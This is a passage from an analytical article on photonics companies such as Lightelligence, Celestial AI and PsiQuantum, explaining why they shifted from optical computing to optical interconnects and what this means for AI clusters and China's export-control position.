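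Lightelligence listed in Hong Kong on 28 April 2026 at HK$183.20 a share, the top of its price range, according to Cheng (2026) in *Deal Analysis*. Yicai Global's *China's Xizhi Tech Pops in Hong Kong Trading Debut* reports that the shares closed 384 percent higher that day, which valued the company at about $10.4 billion, over 600 times its 2025 revenue. The listing raised about $294 million after costs. Seventy percent of that will go to research on both links and computing, so one can't tell from the share price which business investors were betting on.

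Three other firms followed similar paths:

- Celestial AI, a Californian company, first planned an AI accelerator called Orion, in which light would mainly move data. It then concentrated on the links, and the chipmaker Marvell agreed in December 2025 to buy it for $3.25 billion, plus more if sales met certain targets.
- Luminous Computing claimed in 2019 that one of its light-based chips would replace 3,000 boards of Google's TPUs. By 2022, when it raised $105 million, it planned to do the arithmetic electronically and connect the chips with light.
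- Salience Labs left Oxford University in 2021 to build a processor that combined photonics and electronics. Its first commercial product is an optical switch with 32 ports, according to Converge Digest's *Salience Labs Intros 32-Port All-Optical Silicon Photonic Switch*, and it plans versions with 64 and 128. Stanciuc (2026), in *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California*, lists AMD's and Intel's venture arms among the investors in its latest round.

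### Why links are easier

An optical switch does a very simple form of matrix multiplication. It sends light from each of N inputs to one of N outputs, so every weight in its N × N matrix is either 0 or 1. A photonic processor needs the same kind of array but has to set each weight to one of many levels and keep it there.

The receivers are also simpler. A basic link sends each bit as light or dark, so the receiver has to distinguish only two levels, compared with 256 for an 8-bit converter. By the rule that each extra bit doubles a converter's power, an 8-bit ADC that draws 64 milliwatts at 5 billion samples a second would draw half a milliwatt at one bit. The laser power needed falls by the same factor of 128. Many fast links use four levels to send two bits at a time, which still reduces power by a factor of 64. A link can also send a few extra bits so the receiver can find and correct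 errors. An analog multiplication has no such check, so its errors pass into the next layer of the network.

Optical links need no bank of weights and little new software. Lightelligence says its links work below any data protocol, so customers can keep their existing chips and most of their network. It names three obstacles for its computing cards: immature software, the difficulty of manufacturing the next generation at good yield, and customers' caution. Links also face weaker competition because they replace copper cables, which carry fast signals only a short distance, while a photonic processor has to beat digital chips that improve with every generation.

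The market for optical links is much larger than the market for optical computing. The research firm Frost & Sullivan, whose estimates appear in the prospectus, puts Chinese sales of optical links within tightly connected groups of processors at 5.7 billion yuan in 2025, about 90 times the 63.7 million yuan for optical computing products. By 2030 it expects 180.5 billion and 1.46 billion yuan, a ratio of over 120. Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese maker of optical modules that supplies Nvidia, had revenue of 38.24 billion yuan in 2025, according to China Money Network's *Chinese Optical Parts Maker Zhongji Innolight Seeks Record IPO in Hong Kong* (2026). Zhongji Innolight's revenue was about 360 times Lightelligence's, and over half of it came from the United States.

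Companies from other parts of photonics are also developing optical switches. Photonics Online's *Voyant Photonics Advances Into AI Data Center Optical Circuit Switching (OCS)* reports that Voyant, which makes lidar sensors, plans to adapt its chips for data-centre switches. The quantum computing company PsiQuantum announced an optical circuit switch on 28 October 2026. According to Photonics Online's *PsiQuantum Unveils Optical Circuit Switch Technology*, the demonstration chip connects eight inputs to eight outputs and typically loses 1.2 decibels, so about 76 percent of the light gets through. Prospective customers are testing samples.

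PsiQuantum's switch takes up to 3 milliseconds to change its connections. A 400-gigabit-per-second link could send 150 megabytes in that time, so the switch suits connections that stay in place for a long job. The switch is also small. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) compares its eight ports with the 136 on Google's switches, which steer light with mirrors. PsiQuantum already uses a 64 × 64 switch in its quantum systems, but that switch needs barium titanate, which the first commercial products will not use.

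### Celestial's shared memory

Celestial's Photonic Fabric Appliance lets up to 16 accelerators share a pool of memory over optical links. Ding and Diep (2025), who worked for the company, describe an appliance with 16 modules. Each module has a switching chip and two 36 GB stacks of HBM3E on a photonic interposer, plus up to 2 TB of DDR5, which is ordinary server memory. Together the modules offer 32 TB and can exchange 115 terabits a second. Celestial chose germanium-silicon modulators, which are less than 100 µm long and, unlike microrings, are not disrupted when the chip above them heats up.

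Nearly all of the 32 TB is DDR5. The HBM totals 1.15 TB and holds copies of the data in use, so the appliance can approach HBM speed only for data already in the HBM. Each module's optical port carries 7.2 terabits a second, or 0.9 TB/s, which is somewhat less than the bandwidth of one of the fastest HBM3E stacks.

In Ding and Diep's simulations, the appliance increased GPU throughput up to 3.66-fold for a model with 405 billion parameters and up to 7.04-fold for one with a trillion. Delay improved by a factor of only about 1.4, which suggests most of the throughput gain comes from having room to serve more users at once. They checked the simulator against real Nvidia GPUs, but not against a finished appliance.

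The design would increase demand for scarce inputs. Ding and Diep propose replacing one HBM stack on each accelerator with an optical connection to an appliance that contains two stacks for every accelerator it serves. The whole system would therefore need one more stack per accelerator than before. The photonic part can be made on an older production line, but Celestial pairs it with 4 and 5 nm electronics.

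### The firms still building optical computers

Lightelligence still sells computing hardware. Its computing revenue in the first half of 2026 was about four times that of a year earlier. In 2025 it made its first sales of computing hardware for commercial AI systems, worth 11.9 million yuan, and sold another 8.3 million yuan's worth to research users. Its next card, PACE 3, is meant to run large language models, and the company plans to deliver samples in the first half of 2027. By August 2026 it had sent the design of its next hybrid chip to be manufactured, according to Securities Times (2026).

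But in its prospectus, Lightelligence describes these cards as accelerators that take over matrix multiplication while a GPU or another electronic processor does the general computing, control and non-linear steps. A Chinese buyer would therefore still need the electronic processor. The company expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035.

Germany's Q.ANT, which has gone further than most in delivering hardware, installed a photonic processor at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich in 2025 and raised €62 million that year. Neurophos raised $110 million in January 2026 for its T100, and Britain's Lumai raised over $10 million in 2025. The three rounds total just under $200 million, while Salience alone raised $125 million for switches. Microsoft's analog optical computer, which its researchers described in *Nature* in September 2025,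 is a research machine that handles 256 weights at a time. Microsoft tested it on medical imaging and, with the bank Barclays, on a transaction-settlement problem.

### What the companies' choices prove

Lightmatter and Lightelligence had working processors and knew their costs better than any outsider, yet both prioritized optical links. Their choice is fairly strong evidence that optical computing couldn't win many customers at the prices and performance they could offer. It is weaker evidence about what the technology could eventually do, because investors want a return within several years and links offered one sooner than processors did.

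A government cut off from the best chips might accept photonic processors on much worse terms, because it would compare them with whatever it could make at home and wouldn't need a profit. Lightelligence may already receive public money. It reported 192 million yuan of "other income" in 2025, nearly twice its sales, and Chinese companies often record government grants under that heading. Chinese buyers spent only about $9 million in total on optical computing products in 2025, though China is where an alternative to Nvidia should sell best. They could still buy Huawei's chips and some of Nvidia's, so a complete cut-off might increase demand, but demand would have to grow many times over to matter.

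Lightelligence's experience partly supports the idea that photonics offers a way around export controls. The company used several leading foundries until June 2024, then moved later projects to Chinese foundries after the United States announced new export rules at the end of that year. It says the Chinese foundries broadly meet its needs. Its move shows that a photonics firm can change suppliers, but it doesn't name the processes it uses, so it is unclear whether its electronics are made on mature ones.

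### Linking many weaker chips

Optical links may matter more to the export controls than optical processors do, because links help a country make better use of the digital chips it has. Suppose one chip needs 100 milliseconds for a calculation. Ten chips could split the arithmetic and finish it in 10 milliseconds, but if exchanging results takes another 10, they are only five times as fast. Cutting the exchange to 2 milliseconds makes them more than eight times as fast. Faster links especially help weaker chips, because a job needs more of them and they have more results to exchange.

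Huawei has built its AI systems around this idea. Its CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip. It performs about 300,000 TOPS with 16-bit numbers, compared with 180,000 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs with copper. Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast but uses 5.3 times as many chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that it draws about four times as much power as Nvidia's, or more than twice as much per operation. It contains 49 TB of HBM, compared with about 14 TB in Nvidia's.

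Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, is designed to link 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. At about 1,000 TOPS each, the chips together would match the peak 8-bit speed of roughly 4,100 H100s.

China can supply most of the links itself. Caixin's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) puts Huawei's share of the 5.7-billion-yuan market at 98.4 percent and Lightelligence's at 1.4 percent. Lightelligence serves companies that lack Huawei's in-house technology. It developed its LightSphere X system with the GPU designer Biren and the telecoms company ZTE, according to The Standard's *Lightelligence jumps 380 per cent on HKEX debut*. By the time of its prospectus, Lightelligence had installed links in three clusters of about a thousand GPUs each, and by August 2026 LightSphere X was running in clusters of several thousand GPUs.

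The links can also avoid one dependence on leading-edge fabs. Many fast optical modules contain a digital chip that cleans up the signal, and the newest of these chips are made on 3 nm processes. Lightelligence's current links use "linear" modules, which omit this chip.

Optical links can't add to the computing power of a cluster's chips, but they can help a model use more of it. Lightelligence says LightSphere X raises the share of a cluster's peak speed that a model actually uses by more than 50 percent. If every accelerator Huawei makes in 2026 gained 50 percent in this way, and Nvidia's gained nothing, Huawei's output would rise from less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power to less than 6 percent. The number of 7 nm-class wafers and HBM stacks would still limit Huawei's total computing power. Nvidia's customers are also buying optical links.
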